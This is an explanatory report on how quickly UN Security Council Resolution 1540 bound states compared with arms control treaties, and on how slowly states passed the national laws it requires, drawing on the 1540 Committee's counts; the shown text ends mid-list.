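# How Fast Security Council Mandates Take Effect: Resolution 1540, National Law and AI Misuse

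## What does a Security Council resolution oblige states to do, and from when?

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that act without the lawful authority of any state. All fifteen members of the Council, the UN organ with primary responsibility for peace and security, voted in favour. The resolution bound all 191 countries that then belonged to the UN, without any of them having to sign or ratify it.

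But most of what the resolution requires is national laws and controls, and in 2022 the UN still recorded large gaps in them. The Council had called on states to report on their plans by October 2004, yet some had still not sent a first report. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, the Council repeated its call for the missing reports in 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022. The 1540 Committee, made up of all the Council's members, monitors how states carry out the resolution. It was first set up for two years. Its mandate now runs to 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

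A state can come under a legal duty on the day of a vote and, eighteen years later, still lack the national law needed to carry it out. This delay also matters for newer dangers, such as AI systems that could help people build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because a danger can change considerably before a parliament passes a law.

### Where the binding force comes from

Like most treaties, the Charter of the United Nations needed ratification to take effect. Governments signed it in June 1945, and under Article 110 it came into force once the five permanent members of the Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. States that joined later accepted the same terms. In Article 25 the members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". By joining, a state therefore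 consents in advance to the Council's decisions. The Council can act quickly because nine votes are enough to bind every member without new consent, provided that no permanent member uses its veto.

Four other articles define the extent of this power. Article 39 requires the Council first to determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Council may then recommend measures or decide on them. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as interrupting trade and cutting diplomatic relations. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members must act or only some, and obliges them to act directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. Under Article 103, a duty under the Charter prevails over a conflicting duty under any other international agreement. Articles 39 and 41 are in Chapter VII of the Charter, so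 a decision that the Council takes under them is a Chapter VII decision.

In 2004 the Council took the Article 39 step in the resolution's opening line by calling the proliferation of these weapons a threat to international peace and security. Unusually, it was not addressing a particular country or crisis. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing paper for the London institute Chatham House, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) counted only one earlier case of such general rule-making since 1945. That was Resolution 1373 on terrorism, which the Council passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

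Some international lawyers hold that Chapter VII covers only specific situations, so the Council exceeded its powers in adopting Resolution 1540. Ahlström, in *Appendix 11A. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, answered that this limit reflects the Council's past habits and has no basis in the wording of Article 39. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that the Council has acquired a power to legislate, yet still concludes that the resolution binds states. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst argued that states must treat the resolution as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice agrees to rule on the matter. The dispute may well affect how willingly governments comply, but it has little effect on the date their duty began.

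### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States consent to a treaty one at a time. Negotiators agree on a text, adopt it and open it for signature. A state that signs an arms control treaty is usually not yet bound by it. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process and, as the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains, obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, for which many constitutions require a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

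Even after a state joins a treaty, it may have to wait for the treaty to enter into force and become binding, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 but did not enter into force until 29 April 1997, so states that ratified it early were not bound by it until then. States that join after entry into force are bound only once they join.

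A treaty binds only the states that join it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst counted some 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons when Resolution 1540 passed, 164 to the Chemical Weapons Convention and 151 to the Biological Weapons Convention. Nearly every state belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some important ones did not. India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

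### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Appendix 11B. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) has twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that state what the Council decides or asks. Article 25 binds states when the Council "decides" that they shall do something, whereas "calls upon" and "invites" introduce recommendations. On this test, the duties to act at home are all in paragraphs 1 to 3. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, also reads those three as legally binding and the rest as politically binding.

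Paragraph 1 requires states not to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads "any form" to include money, goods and technology as well as the weapons themselves.

Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors under their jurisdiction from doing any of those things. The laws must also prohibit attempting them, acting as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them. The Council mentions terrorist purposes "in particular", but its definition of a non-state actor covers much more than terrorists. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that it includes an ordinary company that transports chemical weapons without a government permit.

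Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", whoever holds them. States must account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport (3(a)), protect them physically (3(b)), and run border controls and police work that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering (3(c)). They must also have controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport of such trade, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations (3(d)).

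It is hard to tell from the text how much this requires of a given country. "Appropriate" and "effective" recur throughout paragraphs 2 and 3, but Ahlström found no criteria for either word and no published drafting record to help interpret them. The definition of related materials is also unclear. It covers materials, equipment and technology in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists, and the Council attached no list of its own. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, examined these references in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). He found that, of the treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a list. The "arrangements" appear to be export control groups with forty or so members each. National lists exist only in countries that already control their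 exports, so customs officers elsewhere had nothing to check shipments against.

Paragraph 4 sets up the 1540 Committee and calls upon states to send it a first report within six months, by 28 October 2004, on the steps they "have taken or intend to take", so a government could respond with a plan. The Committee prescribes no format for these reports.

That is the only date the resolution sets for states, and the Council attached it to a request. The binding paragraphs, 2 and 3, contain no date. Asada concluded that, technically, no UN member would be in breach however long it left the obligations unfulfilled. This probably goes too far. Article 2 of the Charter obliges members to fulfil their duties in good faith, and a government that had made no attempt in twenty years would find it hard to argue that it had done so. But he is right that nobody can name the day on which a state became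 late. Two years after the vote, in Resolution 1673, the Council described full implementation as a "long term task", and although it wanted the missing reports "without delay", it again set no deadline.

The remaining paragraphs soften the demands or support them. Paragraph 5 protects the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties, so Article 103 matters less here than one might expect. Paragraph 6 calls for national control lists "at the earliest opportunity". In paragraph 7 the Council concedes that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to comply, and invites others to help them. In paragraph 11 it says it will monitor implementation closely and may take further decisions, but the resolution contains no sanction for a state that does nothing.

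### Duties to refrain and duties to legislate

A government can meet the duty in paragraph 1 on the day of the vote by not helping terrorists obtain weapons, and most governments were not giving such help anyway. A government may need to instruct its ministries, armed forces and state-owned firms, but it needs no new law to do so. The duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 differ because they require a state to act.

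| Operative paragraph | What a government needs in order to comply | Date set |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no support | Control over its own agencies and firms | None |
| 2: prohibition | Offences with penalties, usually in an act of parliament; police and prosecutors who know them | None |
| 3(a) and (b): accounting, security, physical protection | Rules for the laboratories, plants and carriers that hold the materials; a regulator with inspectors | None |
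| 3(c) and (d): borders and exports | Customs powers and equipment, a licensing office, a control list, penalties | None |
| 4: first report | A written account of steps taken or planned | 28 October 2004 |

Paragraph 2 specifically refers to "laws", and Ahlström notes that in most countries this involves the legislature. Paragraph 3 adds requirements that states need paid staff to carry out. Ahlström thought these could seem "totally unrealistic" to many developing countries because they lack the resources.

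Resolution 1540 binds 191 states but does not by itself forbid a person to make a chemical weapon, because the Council addressed its duties to states. Someone who stores nerve agent in a rented garage has broken no duty to the Council. In most legal systems, a court can convict that person only if national law had defined the offence and its penalty before the act. Paragraph 2 lists the kinds of conduct to prohibit, but it sets no penalty, names no court and does not say whether the prohibition applies to citizens abroad. Even in countries whose constitutions let judges apply international obligations directly, a judge would have trouble with a crime that carries no punishment. Without a specific offence, the prosecutor has to rely on general law, perhaps conspiracy or a breach of the rules on hazardous substances, and may have nothing to charge until somebody has been harmed.

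A national law can give prosecutors details that Resolution 1540 does not contain, as a Swiss statute shows. *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan, 2012), a study of how far states extend their weapons laws beyond their borders, cites Article 34 of Switzerland's Federal Act on War Material of 1996. The article makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to develop, manufacture, broker, acquire or possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also covers acts abroad by Swiss nationals and residents if those acts violate an international agreement that Switzerland has joined.

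### Two measures of time, and the claim to test

A state's duty to adopt a rule and the national law that carries it out take effect at different times, so they need separate measures. *Time to binding force* runs from the first formal proposal of a rule to the day on which it legally binds a given state. *Time to national law* runs from that day to the day on which the state's own law contains the required offence or control.

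For Resolution 1540, the time to binding force was about seven months for every member. Under a treaty it differs from state to state, and a state that stays out is never bound. Time to national law varies by country and by paragraph under both. Britain already had a Biological Weapons Act from 1974, a Chemical Weapons Act from 1996 and an Export Control Act from 2002, so its time to national law was close to zero for much of the resolution. A state joining a treaty can also reduce this time to zero by passing its law before ratifying, but the legislative work then lengthens its time to binding force. A fair comparison between the Council and a treaty therefore has to add the two times together.

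Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst wrote that resolutions of this kind create law "very much more quickly" than treaty-making does. Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, went further, writing that the Council can enact rules that bind all UN members immediately, automatically and without exception, as if they had all instantly ratified a treaty. A treaty on the same subject could have taken years to negotiate, and the states of most concern could have declined to join it. Amending the existing weapons treaties would have faced much the same problems. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected the resolution's effectiveness to depend largely on whether the Committee and supportive governments could get it implemented worldwide, and they warned that this would not be easy.

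Looking back after two years, Ahlström doubted that a binding resolution of this type is necessarily a quick response to an urgent threat. One reason is that a Council decision skips ratification. Ratification is slow partly because it takes a new duty through the national institutions that will have to write the law, whereas a Council decision reaches those institutions only after it is binding. Some UN members objected to this in April 2004, because their parliaments would be obliged to pass laws before they had exercised their constitutional role in accepting the obligation. Skipping ratification shortens the time to binding force, but it may lengthen the time to national law, since a parliament that had no part in accepting the duty has no draft bill ready when the duty takes effect.

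## Does the Council bind states sooner than a treaty does?

Asada claims that Council legislation binds all UN members immediately and without exception. A fair test of this claim has to consider both how soon states are bound and how many are, because a treaty may take effect within weeks for a handful of states and never for the rest.

Supporters of Resolution 1540 mostly emphasized speed. In a public debate six days before the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the American delegate called the draft "the fastest means" of dealing with the threat. The British delegate said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore accepted that a treaty would be ideal but thought negotiating one could take years.

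They had some evidence for this. Talks on a treaty against nuclear terrorism in the General Assembly's legal committee had stalled after years of work. Chile complained that a few states had used the consensus rule to block both a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty on fissile material. More generally, Asada describes the existing terrorism treaties as a patchwork and argues that nothing guarantees governments will finish a new one in time when a new type of terrorism appears.

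But the sponsors claimed only that the Council could adopt the rule quickly. In the same debate, Britain and the United States both said they did not expect states to have finished their legislation by the time of the first reports.

### How the Council adopted Resolution 1540

In early 2003, Britain circulated an informal paper among European Union governments that suggested a Council committee on proliferation, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a drafting history in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* (Datan, 2005). The formal proposal followed on 23 September 2003, when President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution calling on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. Two days later, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the General Assembly that the Council had not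 addressed proliferation for ten years.

A first draft circulated among the five permanent members in October. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that the United States and Britain discussed the early versions between themselves before bringing in the other three, and that Russia had its own informal draft. At times a new text appeared every three or four days. Datan compared two drafts dated 16 and 19 December. In those three days the drafters put the words "Acting under Chapter VII" at the start of the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls, and added that states must "enforce" the controls as well as adopt them. By January the reference to Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

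Paragraph 3 of the final resolution opens the same way as in the draft of 16 December, except for the added word "enforce". So the permanent members had settled at least part of the demand on national governments within three months of Bush's speech. Much of the later bargaining was about other issues, especially whether the resolution would let some states use force against others.

The drafts from December to February called on states to "interdict" suspect shipments if necessary. That wording resembled the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping such shipments, which many governments distrusted. The word was gone from the draft of 24 March 2004, and China agreed to the text only after that. Olberg (2006), in *Implementing Resolution 1540*, attributes the weakening of this passage mostly to Russian pressure. However, China's ambassador told the Council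 in the April debate that his delegation had asked for the deletion.

On 24 March the permanent members officially gave the text to the ten elected members, though earlier drafts had already been circulating more widely. Datan writes that the permanent members deliberately allowed this because such a sensitive subject needed outside input, and they had also held some consultations before that date. Brazil proposed a different approach on 8 April and amendments on 20 April, and its ambassador regretted that the sponsors had taken up only a few of them. Six states (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for a public debate, which is unusual for a draft resolution, and the Council held it on 22 April. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a short history by a disarmament group, names 48 states that spoke, about a quarter of the UN's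 membership. The Council asked each speaker to keep to four minutes.

Pakistan had been the most critical of the elected members. After the vote, its ambassador said that three revisions since the text had reached the full Council had enabled his country to support it (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). The sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request. They had also added the word "henceforth", so that nobody could apply the resolution to past conduct, and had made clear that states need not join treaties they had stayed out of. Other governments won two references to disarmament. The committee's term grew from six months to two years, although the United States had resisted having a committee at all until two weeks before the vote.

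These changes mattered to the governments that asked for them, but states still had a duty to legislate. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judged that the open debate led to very few amendments and that the real negotiations took place in private.

The Council met again at 12.45 p.m. on 28 April, 218 days after Bush's speech. It adopted the resolution by a show of hands, thirteen members explained their votes, and the meeting closed at 1.45. The permanent members had taken 183 of those days to officially show anyone else a text, which left the elected members 35. The other 176 UN members could comment but not vote, and their governments had nothing to ratify.

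So the Council route still involved a slow negotiation among very few governments, but it removed the later stage in which each state decides whether to accept the result.

### From proposal to binding force

The last column of the table below shows what consent each rule needed before it could bind anyone. The starting points are not strictly comparable, because some rules followed a sudden event, others followed a formal proposal, and some treaties grew out of talks with no clear beginning.

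| Rule | Start | Text adopted, signed or opened for signature | First binding force | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 on terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | Same day | Nine Council votes, no veto |
| Resolution 1540 | US proposal, 23 September 2003 | 28 April 2004 | Same day | Nine Council votes, no veto |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moscow talks open, 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | Three named states |
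| Early Notification Convention | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Any three states |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Three named states and 40 others |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British draft, 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 22 states, including three named |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva working group, 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 65 states |
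| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Talks from about 1998 | 14 September 2005 | 7 July 2007 | 22 states |
| Amendment to the nuclear material protection convention | Before April 2004 | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | Two-thirds of the parties |

Resolution 1373 is the most striking entry, because the Council took 17 days to bind all 189 states that were then UN members. As Datan notes, the resolution drew on the text of a recent treaty against the financing of terrorism. The General Assembly had adopted that treaty in December 1999, but it took 28 months to gain enough ratifications to enter into force for its first parties, in April 2002. During that time, the Council imposed some of the same rules on every member. The 17 days leave out the years that negotiators had spent on the borrowed wording. Resolution 1540 had no such model, which may be one reason why it took seven months.

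One could also date the start of Resolution 1540 to January 1992, when the Council's heads of state and government declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace. The Council then had the legal ground for a binding rule of this kind, but it took twelve years to adopt one. The seven months cover only the time after a permanent member decided to push for it.

The treaties took between one month and almost eleven years to enter into force after their texts were ready. Part of the difference comes from the conditions negotiators set for entry into force. The Early Notification Convention needed three states to join and took a month. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, followed by a fixed delay of 180 days, and took more than four years.

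The slowest entry is the 2005 Amendment, which extended the rules on protecting nuclear material to domestic use, storage and transport. When Olberg wrote, the convention had 112 parties, so ratification by two-thirds of them, or 75, would have been enough. But more states kept joining the original convention, which raised the threshold to 102 by the time the Amendment entered into force.

A high ratification threshold protects governments that may not want to accept costly duties until enough others have. A higher threshold does not always take longer to meet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications and got them in 20 months, less time than the Biological Weapons Convention took to reach 22.

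### Two treaties that took effect within months

The sponsors of Resolution 1540 said that treaties take years. Two of the treaties in the table took effect sooner than the resolution did, measured from the event or the talks that led directly to them.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators began their final round of talks in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text ten days later. Their ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the round began. Only the three governments that wrote the treaty had to ratify it for it to take effect. They also left out underground tests, over which talks begun in 1958 had failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States and Britain had tabled a draft of a partial ban in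 August 1962. Counted from that draft, the treaty took more than thirteen months, longer than Resolution 1540 took.

The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident that could send radioactive material across its borders. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Experts at the IAEA in Vienna drafted a text over the summer, and the agency's General Conference adopted it in September. The convention entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the accident. The drafters could build on guidelines the agency had published the year before. States could consent by signature alone, without later ratification, and only three had to consent for the convention to enter into force.

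In both cases the negotiators kept the duties simple and the conditions for entry into force easy to meet. A government complies with the test ban by not testing, and with the notification convention largely by having an office that can send a warning. Neither treaty requires the criminal offences, licensing rules and border controls that Resolution 1540 does. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention are closer comparisons, and both took years. The two fast treaties show that treaties are not always slow, but they are much weaker evidence that a treaty with the content of Resolution 1540 could have been in force by April 2004.

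These treaties also left out important states. France and China never joined the test ban and kept exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The notification convention took effect with very few parties, and most states, but not all, have since joined. The low entry conditions that made these treaties fast also let them start without unwilling states, and the treaties had no way to make those states join later.

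### The objection that the Council skips consent

The Council saves time by not asking states whether they accept a particular rule. Several governments objected to this in the April debate. Cuba's delegate said that states should take on new obligations only through treaties that all could negotiate and that each then signed and ratified. Indonesia held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. India's ambassador accepted that time was short but said that India would not accept norms from outside on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan added that five states with nuclear weapons and a veto were poorly suited to supervise other states' restraint.

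Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that general legislation by the Council overrides two principles. The first is that states are normally free to refuse a rule, by staying out of a treaty or by objecting persistently while a custom forms. The second is that states take part in making law as legal equals. States outside the Council had neither protection under Resolution 1540.

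The usual reply is that every member consented to the Council's decisions in advance when it joined the UN. It is harder to say whether that consent covers general rules. Matthew Happold, writing in 2003 about Resolution 1373, is among the lawyers who would limit Chapter VII to specific situations. Ahlström disagrees, but also sets out an objection specific to weapons, which is that the Charter allows the General Assembly and the Council only to make recommendations on the level of national armaments. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice said that states are bound only by arms limits they have accepted.

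Ahlström still finds nothing in the Charter that makes the resolution plainly unlawful. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that the Council could go beyond them. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Council had created the tribunal for one particular conflict, and the tribunal was ruling on the legality of its own creation. The armaments objection also does not seem to fit Resolution 1540 well. The resolution does not limit the size of any state's arsenal, although paragraph 3 requires states to guard and account for the weapons their governments hold.

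The members that voted for the resolution disagreed about what they had done. Spain, a sponsor, said openly that the Council was legislating for the whole international community. France said that the Council set goals and left the laws and penalties to each state. Algeria's ambassador thought the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted an exception because the danger was urgent and no treaty covered it. Pakistan voted in favour and then said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

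Algeria's argument from urgency probably persuaded most of the doubters. But if the Council may skip consent because a treaty would take too long, its justification weakens once states have had enough time to negotiate one. Several governments drew this conclusion in 2004. Switzerland wanted the measures treated as a provisional regime and reviewed after a time. New Zealand called the draft a stopgap and said that work on a treaty was now urgent, and Algeria wanted treaty talks to run in parallel and finish quickly. Olberg reports that critics similarly suggested the Council could have given the binding measures an expiry date.

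The Council set an expiry date for the committee, which it has repeatedly extended, but set none for the duties. No general treaty has replaced the resolution, so a rule that many states accepted as an emergency measure has become permanent without the negotiation they expected to follow.

Asada supports the resolution but wants states to agree on conditions for future legislation by the Council, partly because he thinks a rule stays effective for longer if governments regard it as legitimate. Indonesia was still objecting to the Council's legislative role in 2007, when the Council held another open debate on the subject. We would need evidence from individual countries to tell whether such objections also delayed national laws.

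### Speed or universality

The Council does not reliably bind states sooner than a treaty binds its first parties. Negotiators can bring a treaty into force within months by keeping its duties modest and requiring only three ratifications. The Council is faster for states that would join the treaty later, and its advantage grows with each year they delay.

The three weapons treaties show how long a treaty can take to bind every state. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count about thirty UN members still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, more than eleven years after it opened for signature. About forty were outside the Biological Weapons Convention after 32 years, and only a few were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 36. Resolution 1540, by comparison, took seven months to bind every UN member.

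The gain is somewhat smaller than that contrast suggests, because many states already had some of the same duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to pass criminal laws against private persons who make or use chemical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar but less detailed provision. For chemical and biological weapons offences, the resolution therefore created a new duty mainly for states outside those conventions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such provision, and according to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the existing treaties did not adequately cover missiles and other means of delivery, or related materials. In those areas, the Council imposed new duties on most states.

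The Nuclear Terrorism Convention gives a rough idea of the time saved on the nuclear part of Resolution 1540. The convention first bound states on 7 July 2007, a little over three years after the resolution, and the gap is longer for states that were not among the first to join. The comparison is imperfect because the convention covers crimes involving radioactive material and nuclear devices and has nothing like the resolution's export controls. A treaty with such controls might well have taken longer or failed.

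Resolution 1540 took seven months, but it was a proposal that succeeded, and the Council had made general rules of this kind only once before. Any permanent member can block a draft, and China held out until the passage on interdiction was removed. The five permanent members also had little to lose, because the text was aimed at private persons and did not affect their own arsenals. On a subject that divided them, the Council might take longer than a treaty conference or produce nothing, whereas a treaty can begin with the states that agree.

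When the five permanent members agree, the Council's most distinctive advantage is that it can bind every state. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst hoped that this would remove safe havens for terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. A trafficker may need only one country outside a treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan were still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 34 years, but Resolution 1540 obliged them to outlaw private work on nuclear weapons from the same day as every other state.

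## What have states put into law under Resolution 1540, and when?

Every few years, the 1540 Committee counts how many states have a given kind of law, regardless of when they passed it. Its reports of 2006, 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022 contain these counts, and one has to use the changes between reports to infer how long states took to legislate. In principle, one could measure the delay directly by looking up when each state passed the required statutes.

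By 2008 about half of all members had a recorded law against making nuclear or chemical weapons privately, and by 2016 at least three-quarters did. Far fewer had rules for guarding the materials. In its 2022 review, the Committee found only 40% of the measures it looks for in that area.

### First reports

Fifty-nine states, about three in ten, sent a first report by the deadline of 28 October 2004, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2006). The total reached 124 by mid-December 2005 (1540 Committee, 2005) but rose by only five in the next four months. By then the chairman had sent five rounds of reminders. Of the 62 states that had still not reported in April 2006, 55 were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific.

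Later reports came in slowly. The United Nations counted 155 reporting states in 2008, and the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) gives the total as 168. It was 176 in April 2016. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) lists Mozambique as the 185th state to report, leaving eight that had not. The Committee wrote to those eight again in September 2025, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The total was still 185 in March 2026, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a preview of a Council meeting.

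Many governments sent only a first report, which could consist largely of plans. States had sent 430 reports by April 2016, 331 of which arrived between 2004 and 2008, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). At that point 63 states had reported only once, and in 2022 the number was 61. The Committee therefore has only one account from the government itself for roughly a third of the states that reported, and that account is often well over fifteen years old.

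A state that has not reported may still have relevant laws. The 1540 Committee noted in 2006 that all 62 states that had not reported belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 55 to the Chemical Weapons Convention and 42 to the Biological Weapons Convention. It thought they should be able to report soon on how they had put those treaties into national law. The Committee's experts later drew up matrices for non-reporting states as well, so the counts of laws do not depend on whether a state has reported.

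### How the Committee fills in a matrix

The Committee has kept a matrix for each state since 2005. Its experts draft each matrix, mostly from the state's own reports, and add official information from other sources, including what governments have told international organisations. By 2016 they relied increasingly on laws and other government documents that they found themselves. The state can comment on the draft before the Committee approves it, and the Committee publishes the approved matrix if the state consents.

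For each act that paragraph 2 prohibits, the experts check separately for a national law and for a penalty or other means of enforcement. They do this for each of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the ban on manufacture takes up six fields. In 2016 the Committee counted 332 fields per state for paragraphs 2 and 3. Dividing its totals by the number of member states gives 78 fields for the prohibitions, 98 for accounting, security and physical protection, and 156 for borders and exports. Border and export controls therefore account for nearly half of the fields in any overall score.

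*1540 Matrices*, the 1540 Committee's guide to the tables, explains the four possible entries in a field. An X is a recorded measure, which means the experts found evidence of a relevant step. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be directly relevant. "NA" means the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it does not possess the materials or facilities concerned. A blank means the experts had too little information to fill in the field.

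### Laws against making and acquiring weapons

By 2006 the 1540 Committee had processed reports from 127 states. It found at least some prohibitions on chemical weapons in the laws of 69 of them, on nuclear weapons in 60 and on biological weapons in 56. It also observed that most of these laws were older than the resolution. States with older laws therefore already had part of the required legislation when the resolution was adopted, and the Council could take little credit for it.

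The 2008 count was higher than the 2006 count, but from 2008 on the Committee included every member state (192 at the time), even those that had never reported. One therefore cannot treat the rise as two years of new legislation.

| Recorded measure | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law against making nuclear weapons | 97 | 115 | 146 |
| Penalty for making them | 76 | 92 | 117 |
| Law against making chemical weapons | 105 | 135 | 161 |
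| Penalty for making them | 96 | 123 | 142 |
| Law against making biological weapons | 86 | 112 | 129 |
| Penalty for making them | 83 | 95 | 105 |
| Law against transporting chemical weapons | 31 | 50 | 106 |
| Law against financing nuclear weapons activity | 66 | 125 | 158 |
| Law on means of delivery for nuclear weapons | 30 | 39 | 41 |

These numbers give a rough estimate of how long the typical state took. By 2008, about four years after the vote, more than half of the 192 members had laws against making nuclear and chemical weapons. Laws on biological weapons reached that level between 2008 and 2011. Penalties took longer. Exactly half of all members had penalties for chemical weapons in 2008, but the counts for nuclear and biological weapons were still just under half in 2011, seven years after the vote. Both had passed half by 2016.

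The estimate probably overstates the progress of states that started with no such laws, because it also includes every state whose laws were in place before 2004. In 2016, twelve years after the vote, the Committee had still found no law against making nuclear weapons in 47 states, none against making chemical weapons in 32 and none against making biological weapons in 64.

Of the subjects in the table, states legislated most slowly on means of delivery for nuclear weapons, meaning missiles and other unmanned systems designed to carry them. The number of states with such a law rose by eleven in eight years. The 1540 Committee explained in 2016 that the nuclear and terrorism treaties leave these systems out, and that many states had legislated only for what the treaties required. The Council's decision therefore had to bring about these laws almost on its own, and by 2016 barely a fifth of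 members had one.

Bans on chemical transport, by contrast, are among the better signs that Resolution 1540 itself led states to legislate. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require such a ban, yet the number of states that had one more than tripled between 2008 and 2016. The experts could, however, have produced part of that increase by reading existing laws more generously. The increase in laws on financing is harder to attribute to the resolution, because most states relied on general laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and few had written one specifically for weapons proliferation.

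Some of the Committee's comparisons make progress look faster than its data support. In its 2011 summary, the 1540 Committee wrote that at least 140 states had prohibited the spread of these weapons in law, up from 65 in 2006. But in 2006 it had examined only 127 states and found some prohibitions in 82. The Committee also wrote in the 2011 report that 166 states penalised at least one prohibited activity, up from 63 in 2008, yet in the same report it counted 96 states that had penalties for chemical weapons in 2008. The Committee may have applied a stricter test to the earlier years, but either way, the counts for a single act, such as manufacture, are a safer guide to progress.

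### Controls on materials, borders and exports

Paragraph 3 requires more than a criminal code, and the record for it is weaker. The table below shows recorded measures as a share of all possible measures, first by paragraph and then by weapon type.

| Area | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (paragraph 2) | 66% | 77% |
| Accounting, security and physical protection (3(a) and (b)) | 42% | 40% |
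| Borders and exports (3(c) and (d)) | 43% | 51% |
| Nuclear weapons, all areas | 51% | 61% |
| Chemical weapons, all areas | 50% | 58% |
| Biological weapons, all areas | 42% | 50% |

The Committee also recorded 79% of possible measures for paragraph 1 in 2022. That figure mostly reflects what governments say about themselves. The equivalent count in 2016 was 139 states that had explicitly committed themselves not to support non-state actors.

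For nuclear materials, the result depends heavily on which measure one looks at. In 2016, 179 states had a legal basis for keeping account of nuclear material in production, mainly because they had safeguards agreements with the IAEA, under which the agency checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Only 108 had a way to enforce the accounting. Just under half the membership, 94 states, had rules for physical protection, such as guarding a site against theft, up from 61 in 2008.

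The numbers for chemical and biological weapons were lower and had almost stopped rising. In 2016, 55 states had rules for the physical protection of chemical materials, only two more than in 2011, and the 1540 Committee described chemical security as virtually static. Fifty states had such rules for biological materials, and 52 required laboratories or producers to account for dangerous biological agents in production. Living agents are harder to account for because they can multiply, so an inventory of fixed quantities will not capture them. The Committee noted this in 2006 and suggested that controls would have to rely mainly on records of who holds which agents.

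Border controls look much better at first. By 2016 at least 176 states had relevant border or customs laws for each type of weapon, compared with 114 to 120 in 2008. A general customs law probably accounts for many of these entries. The more specific controls were rarer:

- Export licences for nuclear-related goods existed in 114 states, for chemical ones in 112 and for biological ones in 83.
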